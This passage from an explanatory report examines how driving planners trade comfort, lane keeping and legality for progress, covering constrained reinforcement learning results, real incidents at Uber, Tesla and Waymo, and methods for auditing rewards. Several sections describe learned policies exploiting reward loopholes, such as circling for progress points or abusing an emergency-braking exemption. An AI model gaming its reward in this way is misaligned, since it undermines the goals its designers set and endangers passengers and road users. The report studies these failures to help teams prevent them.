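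On NAVSIM, the targets were 99 per cent for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. The reward was the weighted part of EPDMS, which includes comfort and lane keeping. Traffic lights were left out because the planner almost always obeyed them. All columns of the table except the last describe the original scenes.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | History comfort | EPDMS, original scenes | EPDMS, synthetic scenes |
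|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.976 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.978 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO with constraints | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with constraints | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.978 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Both methods with constraints scored well above the imitation-trained planner, though they made somewhat less progress. This is good evidence that constraints can protect the qualities they cover. Neither method reached 99 per cent for staying on the road, so setting a target in training doesn't guarantee that a planner will meet it in harder scenes. The experiment provides little evidence about comfort, which Girgis and colleagues left in the weighted reward.

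### Taking rough actions away

Rothenhäusler and colleagues go further and prevent the policy from choosing uncomfortable actions. They trained policies in PufferDrive, a two-dimensional simulator that uses roads and traffic from Waymo's recordings. Every tenth of a second, a policy picks one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering rates. The reward covers reaching a goal, colliding and leaving the road, but not comfort. Each policy trained for two billion steps on 80,000 scenes. The results are averaged over three training runs and come from tests on 10,000 other scenes of about nine seconds each.

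Comfort here means keeping acceleration and jerk, both along the road and sideways, within limits taken from earlier work by Bae and colleagues. The normal profile uses thresholds for seated passengers, while the aggressive profile uses the extremes of observed human driving.

When no limits were imposed, the policies exceeded even the aggressive profile's limits on far more than a quarter of their steps, most often for sideways jerk. At worst, jerk reached about 46 times its limit and acceleration nearly twice its limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that these policies avoid collisions by swerving and braking at the last second in ways no passenger would accept, so their safety figures partly measure how harsh a maneuver the simulator allows.

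The coarse set of actions probably accounts for some of the violations. If two neighbouring accelerations differ by 1 m/s², switching between them in a tenth of a second implies a jerk of 10 m/s³. A policy can therefore break the limits without gaining anything from it. The score still doesn't reflect the lost comfort, because the reward doesn't penalise it.

To enforce the limits, the simulator works out before each step which actions would keep the car within them. For forward motion, this is simple. If the current acceleration is a, the jerk limit is j and a step lasts Δt, the next acceleration must lie between

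max(a_min, a − j × Δt) and min(a_max, a + j × Δt)

where a_min and a_max are the limits for braking and speeding up.

Steering is harder because sideways acceleration depends on speed as well:

sideways acceleration ≈ v² × tan(δ) / L

Here v is the speed, δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. With a sideways acceleration limit of 4 m/s² and axles 3 m apart, the front wheels can turn by about 26 degrees at 5 m/s but only 1.7 degrees at 20 m/s. The limit on sideways jerk restricts steering further.

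For any steering rate, the simulator can calculate exactly which accelerations are allowed. It does this for 17 steering rates and then searches for a large rectangle of allowed combinations. Every action in the rectangle keeps the car within the limits.

One way to use the rectangle is to keep the original menu and clip each action to the nearest allowed value. Suppose the menu runs from −0.6 to 0.6 rad/s in steps of 0.1, but only rates between −0.05 and 0.05 rad/s are allowed. Clipping changes the six negative rates to −0.05 and the six positive rates to 0.05, and leaves zero unchanged. The policy still has 13 actions but only three different steering rates, which makes fine corrections impossible. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse.

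The adaptive method spreads all 13 options across the allowed range. The middle option repeats the last action where possible. The drawback is that the same option produces different steering in different situations, so the policy also receives the limits of the current range as an input.

| Limits and method | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comfort limits | 98.74 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
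| Aggressive profile, clipped | 96.77 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| Aggressive profile, adaptive | 96.89 | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| Normal profile, clipped | 92.51 | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| Normal profile, adaptive | 92.73 | 2.27 | 1.15 |

The limits worked. With either method, violations almost disappeared, and the few that remained were tiny.

Enforcing the limits under the aggressive profile more than tripled collisions and nearly tripled road departures. The increase in collisions was about one for every 85 cars, in drives of about nine seconds. Under the normal profile, collisions were almost five times as common as without limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that enforcing the limits "costs little", pointing to a fall of under two percentage points in goals reached, but a team that cares about safety would not consider these increases small.

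The adaptive method's advantage over clipping is also modest. Under the aggressive profile, the difference in collisions is no larger than the variation between training runs, and under the normal profile the clipped version collided less. These results suggest that grid collapse does less harm than the comfort limits themselves.

The limits also didn't make the ride gentle. With the adaptive method, forward acceleration lay between the normal and aggressive limits on about 74 per cent of steps. Rothenhäusler and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy isn't overcautious, but a passenger would feel the car speed up and brake like an aggressive driver on those steps. This can happen because the policy gains nothing in training by staying well below the limit.

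### Should emergencies be exempt?

A comfort limit can lengthen an emergency stop. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s can brake at up to 5 m/s², but a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ means it takes a full second to reach that level. The car needs about 30 m to stop, compared with 22.5 m if full braking were available at once. Real brakes also take time to build up, so the true difference would be smaller, but a few metres can decide whether the car hits someone.

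Rothenhäusler and colleagues reply that a team can choose a looser profile if it wants to allow the policy more manoeuvres. The aggressive profile already covers the extremes of human driving, so it excludes only manoeuvres that people wouldn't make. They add that the limits rarely change what the policy does.

The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. A simulated car that changes its acceleration at 46 times the human limit avoids some collisions that a real car could not, so 0.48 per cent is not a realistic baseline. A better comparison would be a policy limited only by what tyres, brakes and steering can physically do.

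The second part is less convincing. If the limits rarely mattered, collisions would not have tripled. They probably matter most in the few seconds before a crash, which make up a tiny share of driving. Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that the comfort limits lie well within what a car can physically do, and an alert driver may well use that extra capacity to avoid hitting a child.

An exemption for emergencies would help, but it needs a trigger, which the policy would learn to exploit. If harder braking became available whenever a collision was less than a second away, a policy rewarded for speed could follow other cars closely and rely on the exemption to stop. A large penalty for each use would discourage this. The team could also judge the policy by how often it gets into emergencies, not just by whether it escapes them.

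### Matching the form to the objective

Jerk and acceleration suit a hard limit because the simulator can calculate them one step ahead. The limit should be near the most the car can safely do, and below it a penalty should rise steeply as the ride gets rougher. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also regard limits and penalties as complementary, though their own policies had no comfort penalty. With both, an error in the penalty could make the ride somewhat rough but not violent.

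A limit on how often the car strays, as in constrained RL, suits lane keeping better than a limit on single actions, which would miss a slow drift. Engineers would still have to check where the remaining failures occur, because the average can be acceptable even if the car strays every time at one junction.

Ranking works when people agree on which objective should give way, as when a car crosses a lane line to avoid hitting a child. It protects comfort poorly, because most people would rank comfort below safety and legality but would not give it up for a trivial gain in either. Comfort and journey time need to be priced against each other, because passengers will accept a slightly less comfortable ride if it is slightly shorter, and a slightly longer one if it is more comfortable.

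All of these methods have trouble keeping consecutive plans consistent until training compares each plan with the next. A new penalty or limit also does nothing about roughness that the test controller smooths away before scoring. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking the whole scoring process after any change to the rules, including whether optimising the new score improves driving.

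## Has an objective been traded away on public roads?

Cars on public roads have traded one objective for another, but the official documents that explain how this happened mostly attribute it to rules that engineers designed. None of the cases below shows a learned policy getting worse in one respect while training raised its score, a pattern seen in benchmark tests of several planners. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders see very little of how companies train their software.

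When a car drives badly, its policy may have learned to drive that way because doing so raised its score in training. But an engineer may also have written a rule that allows the behaviour, or the software may have misread the road.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each switch discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting her path incorrectly. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds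 before impact.

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator, who was supposed to take over. After that second, it would brake up to the two limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

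The delay probably made the crash worse. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within both limits would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant, with no limit on jerk, would have cut it to about 17 mph, although real brakes take time to reach full force.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could trigger needless extreme manoeuvres. Streetsblog (2018) relayed a journalist's explanation that needless braking also makes the ride less comfortable. Comfort may have been part of the reason, but there was also a safety argument. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though needless braking may not have caused those crashes.

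Engineers therefore chose the delay, and it mattered because of perception errors. It limited abrupt movement but reduced safety, which is the reverse of the losses on benchmarks and similar to the effect of the comfort limits that increased collisions in simulation. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

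Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when this could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. It also stopped discarding an object's earlier positions and left Volvo's own emergency braking system switched on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

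### A setting for rolling stops

Tesla's rolling stops are the clearest case of an objective being traded away deliberately. In October 2020, Tesla added a feature to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The feature worked only if seven conditions were met, which Tesla listed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For example, the driver had to have the feature enabled in the settings, and the software had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby.

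Engineers had decided when the car could break the law, so the behaviour need not have come from training. Tesla knew of no collisions. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update.

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD, and Fortune (2023) reported that the faults again included failing to come to a complete stop. A policy that imitates human drivers could learn rolling stops from them even after a written rule allowing such stops is removed, but it is unknown whether this happened at Tesla.

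### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that braked suddenly on clear roads, a problem known as phantom braking. It had received 354 complaints and estimated that 416,000 cars could be affected (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022).

The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, by which time it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is an average deceleration of 3.4 m/s², nearly three times the level that ALF's comfort reward treats as uncomfortable on fast roads.

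Error is the most likely explanation. Drivers saw nothing ahead that would explain the braking, and many described sunny roads with shadows on them. NHTSA also found that some of the data fitted the timing of Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But a person or a training process also has to set how certain the software must be before it brakes. Lowering that threshold reduces missed hazards but causes more phantom braking, and no public document shows where Tesla set it.

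Tesla updated the software in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action because it had found no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes and the hazard seemed low. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Passengers still lost comfort, but a regulator concerned with safety had little reason to pursue that.

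### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.88 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most reports describe cars that drove through red lights or moved into opposing lanes.

A car could run red lights because its objective rewarded progress and gave traffic law too little weight, or because its software mistook a red light for a green one. Some drivers complained that FSD failed to detect or display the signal correctly, which is consistent with the second explanation. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since made a fix. That pattern suggests a local cause, such as a confusing signal or a map error, rather than a general tendency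 to run red lights. For the other incidents, the public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

Another complaint about Tesla concerns speed. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that the company's Robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency had not made a finding.

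### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall comes closest to showing how one objective can accidentally override another. After the company widely deployed new software in mid-September 2025, some of its cars began to stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. During some stops, the software then classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path.

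Engineers had chosen both objectives, staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way. The software prioritized them in the wrong order, but this did no visible harm until the predictions changed. Waymo doesn't explain whether training or hand-written code set that order. Either way, updating one part of the software can make a car stop meeting an objective that the team never changed.

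By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

But the incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November 2025, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January the count was 23 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At least four violations came after the update, although Waymo pointed to a "material improvement" (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

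One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Because the car acted on a wrong answer, the incident is not evidence that its software traded legal compliance for progress.

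On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found most of the incidents happened after the fix. This is a reason to doubt the fix, but it doesn't show that the incident rate rose, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

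NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, by its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers the reaction after the child appeared, not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school with children about. NHTSA is asking how Waymo intends its cars to behave there.

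### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Companies don't publish the objectives they use to train the software in their cars. Waymo's researchers have described rewards in papers, such as the two-term reward Lu and colleagues used, but the company may train its robotaxis with quite different ones.

Public reporting mainly covers crashes. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes within one or five days of learning about them, though NHTSA found that Tesla had filed many reports months late, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD*. Violations that don't cause a crash become known only if someone notices them, as when cameras on Austin's school buses filmed passing cars. Nothing comparable measures how roughly a robotaxi brakes or how far it drives from the middle of its lane.

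Complaints can reveal a rough ride, but most go to the manufacturer. In the phantom-braking case, NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla had received 25,731. Passengers are also unlikely to complain about a ride that has become only slightly rougher.

Regulators can demand much more information than the public sees. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for vehicle logs, test results and the reason for each relevant software change (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). For each crash, it also asked how the software had classified the traffic signals and what action the software had planned. NHTSA did not specifically ask for the training objective, although Tesla's answers to its broad questions about design might reveal some of it.

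Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

### What data would settle the question

For a car that runs a red light, the logs that NHTSA requested would narrow down the cause:

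| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The software missed the light or classified it as green | Perception error |
| It classified the light as red, and a written rule let the car go | Engineers' choice |
| It classified the light as red, and a learned planner still chose to go | Learned trade or planning error |

A planner that drives through a light it has correctly classified as red may have learned that going earns a higher score, or it may have failed to learn that stopping does. Investigators with the training objective and its weights could tell which by scoring both actions in the same scene. The violation comes from the objective if going scores higher, and from a failure to learn the objective if stopping does. Retraining the planner with only the red-light weight changed would be a stronger test.

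A gradual loss of comfort or lane keeping wouldn't show up in a single incident. To show whether one had happened, a company would have to release more than pass rates. It would need to publish measurements of jerk, braking and lane position for each software version, along with the scores it used to choose between versions. The versions would also need to drive on similar roads in similar traffic, because expanding into a busier city could make the average ride rougher even if the policy stayed the same.

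## How can a team find the loss before deployment?

A company can examine its driving policy much more closely than outsiders can, because it has the training objective, earlier versions of the policy and a simulator to compare them in. It can start by checking the objective before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight such checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the rewards in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them.

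### Eight checks on a reward

| Check | What it looks for | Example or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a method of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 publications rewarded methods |
| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 rewards |
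| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy misbehaves in a way that earns reward | A car circles forever to collect points for progress |
| Missing attributes | An outcome people want has no term | Passenger experience |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms charge for the same outcome | A crash penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The team tuned the reward until the policy behaved | All 8 teams that described their process |
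| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 publications |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. For example, a reward tuned by trial and error can work for one algorithm after a short training run but go wrong when the team trains for longer or moves to new roads. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designers learn something new about what they want by watching a policy.

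The preference-ordering check needs two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its trip and then crashes. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and in seven of them the crash earned more. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and pays one point per metre. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none. By Knox and colleagues' calculation, the crash itself costs about two points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

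The check on indifference points adds a third drive, a successful trip, and asks how much risk would make driving and staying parked equally good. If G is the total reward for a drive and p is the chance of success, the two are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards that passed the first check was for crossing a junction. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting for the full 20 seconds scores −1. Driving and waiting have the same average score when 83.5% of crossings succeed, so driving scores higher unless more than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Because the crossing is about 20 m long, a car could crash about every 110 m and still score as well as one that waits.

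All nine rewards permitted more dangerous driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest allowed about one crash per kilometre, around 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for those teenagers. Their figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but no reasonable change to these assumptions would close a gap that large.

A team may deliberately set a small crash penalty, because with a large one, a policy that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

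The check for missing attributes is the most relevant to comfort. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that increases with progress but has no term for passengers' experience. They list other outcomes that a driving reward might need to account for, including journey time, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the car and effects on people outside it.

Finding a missing attribute is easier than defining it. Late braking can frighten a passenger who doesn't know whether the car has detected the queue ahead, even if the stop is safe. Passengers could rate each ride, but Knox and colleagues point out that such ratings are biased and that whether people use the service again may be more informative.

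### Do newer rewards pass?

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand. Most of the rewards they reviewed still just added their terms together. They suggest that software that generates dangerous scenarios could be a first step towards automatic checks.

The same calculation works for newer scores such as PDMS and EPDMS. Suppose the car starts from rest in a scene where the reference plan moves well ahead, so that staying still scores zero for progress and full marks for everything else.

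| Reward or score | Crash | Staying parked | Success | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: even a certain crash earns more |
| Junction crossing | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 17% |
| PDMS | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 42% |
| EPDMS | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 31% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The newer scores all rank a crash below staying parked, which is an improvement, but they still reward some very risky plans. A plan with full progress and a 40 per cent chance of hitting another car within four seconds has a higher expected PDMS than waiting.

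A policy won't necessarily take the risks that its reward allows. The policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained rarely caused collisions, because a policy that can reach its goal without crashing gets more reward by doing so. The reward's weakness matters when the policy can make progress only by taking a risk.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward's ranking of drives matches a person's. A simple version would compare many pairs of drives and compute

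(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs)

The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. A team should also read the list of disagreements, because a reward could match people's preferences on 95 per cent of pairs and still rank a crash above a parked car. According to the paper, the metric is unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

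### Is lane keeping an objective or a habit?

Under Knox and colleagues' first check, a fall in lane keeping may not be a loss. They classify rewards for staying near the lane centre as shaping, which means a hint about how to drive well rather than a measure of whether the drive went well. Their rule, taken from standard textbooks, is to reward outcomes and let the policy learn how to achieve them.

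A reward meant to guide a policy can make it drive worse. Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a simulated race car for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that it missed the best racing line partly because of this reward. A planner that leaves the centreline as its score rises might likewise be losing a habit that limited its performance.

Some forms of shaping avoid this harm. For instance, a reward can add points when the policy moves towards the centreline and subtract the same number when it moves away. These points cancel over a drive that starts and ends at the same distance from the centreline, so the shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail had this guarantee.

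*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) treats reward hacking as a reminder that designers should specify how a system should reach an outcome. Rewarding only outcomes also requires a simulator that can produce all of them. If the simulated traffic only replays a recording, other drivers don't brake or swerve when the car drifts towards them, so the simulator can't reproduce the full consequences of drifting.

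To tell an objective from a habit, a team can look at cases where the car has a good reason to depart from it. Braking hard for a child is right, but it still throws the passengers forward, so smoothness is a real objective that safety outweighs in this case. Moving half a metre over to pass a parked van usually leaves nobody worse off, which suggests that staying near the centreline is a habit.

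A team can also ask who would object if the car stopped keeping to the centre of its lane for no reason. Gentle wandering within the lane may bother nobody on an empty road, but in traffic it can leave a cyclist less room, make the car harder for an oncoming driver to predict, and worry the passengers. Lane keeping helps prevent these problems. A team that can measure clearance, predictability and passengers' confidence directly has little need to reward lane position, but until then it is a useful substitute.

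Some lane rules are objectives in their own right because traffic law requires them. Knox and colleagues accept that a reward for keeping right may count as an outcome where the law requires it, but they class penalties for entering the oncoming lane as reward shaping. That seems too strict, since their own list of outcomes includes obeying the law.

A team can keep measuring lane position even if the reward omits it, and look at a sample of the new failures whenever the pass rate falls. The measure needs fixing if the car mostly moved over for parked vans, and the planner needs fixing if the car drifted on clear roads. A team can't tell from pass rates alone how much of ReCogDrive-2B's 5.8-point fall came from each kind of failure.

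### Testing the score before training

An audit starts with a list of the outcomes the team wants. The team considers everyone the drive affects, including passengers, cyclists, other drivers and residents, and writes down what each would notice if the driving got worse. For each outcome, the team records how to measure it and which term of the score, if any, responds to it. The team lists habits such as staying near the centreline separately, with the outcomes they protect.

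The team can then make pairs of plans that differ in one quality and compare their scores. To test for weaving, they could take a smooth plan and add a small side-to-side movement, keeping the speed, end point and clearance almost the same. If the score doesn't change, they can increase the movement in small steps to find the point, if any, at which the score starts to change. If the score falls, they can work out how much extra progress would cancel the fall, and ask passengers whether they would accept that exchange.

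A team can also use pairs to test a proposed repair without any training. Zhu and colleagues found that their wrong-way plans scored the same as correct ones on PDMS, then recalculated the scores with a term for driving direction. The wrong-way plans scored 0.157 lower on average with a weight of 2, and 0.278 lower with a weight of 5. Both drops are much smaller than the penalty from making direction a gate, so a planner could still recover some of the loss through progress.

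The pairs should come from easy scenes as well as hard ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that chooses driving scenes to help a designer improve a reward. In tests with a simulated designer, it worked better than choosing random scenes or the hardest ones. One useful scene was a road with only two other cars, where the flawed reward led the automated car to crash.

### Comparing versions

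After training, the team runs the old and new policies on the same scenes and records the underlying measurements as well as the pass rates. Comfort measurements would include peak acceleration, braking and jerk in both the requested path and the simulated motion. Lane-keeping measurements would include the distance from the centreline and how long each departure lasts. Averages can hide a few rough rides, so the team should also compare the worst 1 per cent. Average progress can rise simply because fewer plans score zero, so Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting progress with the safety checks that affect it.

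If engineers notice odd behaviour, they can use Knox and colleagues' test for loopholes. They edit the drive as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.

The team should decide before training how much of each quality it is willing to lose. It might let average peak jerk rise by 5 per cent and lane keeping fall by one percentage point, but allow no increase in wrong-way driving. Passengers can help set these limits. Knox and colleagues suggest valuing outcomes by what people would pay for them, which would put a slightly rougher ride and a slightly shorter one on the same scale.

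Each limit should apply to the change from a fixed reference version, not from the previous release. If each release may lose one point of lane keeping from the one before, six releases can together lose as much as ReCogDrive-2B did without any release breaking the limit.

### How many scenes are enough?

Suppose a planner keeps its lane in 86 per cent of scenes, and the team wants to know whether a new version is two percentage points worse. If it tests each version on a separate set of n scenes, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about

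√( 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / n )

Testing both versions on the same scenes reduces this error, because only scenes where the result changes contribute to the difference. If the new version fails in 4 per cent of scenes that the old one passed, and passes in 2 per cent that the old one failed, the standard error is

√( (0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02²) / n )

| Scenes | Standard error, separate scenes | 95% margin (points) | Standard error, same scenes | 95% margin (points) |
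|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,146 | 0.0045 | ±0.9 | 0.0022 | ±0.4 |
| 450 | 0.023 | ±4.5 | 0.012 | ±2.3 |

A two-point fall is clear on the larger set, whether the comparison uses the same scenes or separate ones. With 450 scenes, it is within the margin of error even when the scenes are the same. In Zhu and colleagues' results, Qwen-Drive's lane keeping fell by 1.2 points on the full test set but appeared to rise by 1.6 points on 450 difficult scenes, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The difficult scenes may differ from the rest, but 450 scenes are too few to show a 1.2-point fall reliably.

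These calculations treat every scene as independent, although scenes from one drive tend to be similar. For ReCogDrive-8B, whose lane keeping fell by 2.5 points, sampling individual scenes gave an interval of 2.0 to 2.9 points, while sampling whole drives gave 1.4 to 3.7. The second interval is about 2.6 times as wide, so for this comparison the 12,146 scenes gave roughly as much information as 1,900 independent ones. A team in this position would learn more by adding new drives than by taking more scenes from existing drives.

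The team should approve a new version only if the whole confidence interval for the change stays within the permitted loss. With a limit of one point and only 450 scenes, even a planner that hadn't changed would usually fail this test. The team would then need more scenes, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the loss is small. On a very large set, a fall too small to matter can be statistically significant.

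Checking many measures also produces false alarms. If a team runs 30 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, it should expect one or two to look significant. Zhu and colleagues used stricter thresholds to allow for this. A company screening for losses might tolerate more false alarms, since each one requires only a second look, whereas a missed loss affects passengers.

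None of this accounts for variation between training runs. To find out whether a new reward causes a loss, a team has to train several policies with the old reward and several with the new one, then compare the two groups.

### Changing the controller and holding measures back

The team then repeats the comparison with a different method of execution, since RL helped three planners under one method and harmed them under another. It should test three controllers: the one the real car will use, one that follows the plan more closely, and one that responds later. For each policy, the first plan in a scene should be the same under every controller, as it was in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so that any difference comes from execution and what follows from it.

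If the results disagree, engineers can make the car follow its first plan without replanning. If the disagreement disappears, it probably depends on how the planner responds to the new situations the car reaches. A gain that appears with only one controller may still be useful, but the team has to treat the planner and controller as a single product and repeat the audit whenever either changes.

A team should keep some measures out of training so that it can use them to check the result. Rewarding low jerk makes it weaker evidence of comfort (Goodhart's law), so a team that trains on jerk could check comfort with passengers' ratings. Choosing between versions is also a form of optimisation. If engineers train 20 versions and release the one with the best rating, that rating will probably overstate how good the version is, so they need ratings from new rides to check it.

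When a team holds a measure back from training, nothing in training directly protects the quality it measures. For important qualities, the team therefore needs at least two measures, one for training and one for checking. It will also have to replace the checking measure from time to time, because engineers who keep revising the reward until the check passes are gradually training on it.

### Qualities that nobody listed

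An audit can test only for qualities that someone has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and that the system inevitably meets others. It proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in the original situations, and having the system avoid risks where that evidence is ambiguous. This could make a car more careful on unfamiliar roads, but it wouldn't tell the team which quality the reward had left out.

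People who ride in the car or watch it drive can notice things that aren't on the list. Passengers should be able to describe a problem in their own words, because a form that asks only about braking and steering will mostly collect complaints about those two things. Reviewers can watch the old and new versions handle the same scene without knowing which is which or how either scored. Software that flags unusual drives can help them choose which drives to watch, but the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested were unreliable, so reviewers should also watch some chosen at random.

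When someone reports a new kind of problem, engineers can define a measurement for it and apply that to recordings from earlier versions to find out when the problem began and whether training made it worse. A lack of reports is weaker evidence, because even if reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen rides and see nothing wrong, a fault they would have recognised could still affect one ride in 100.
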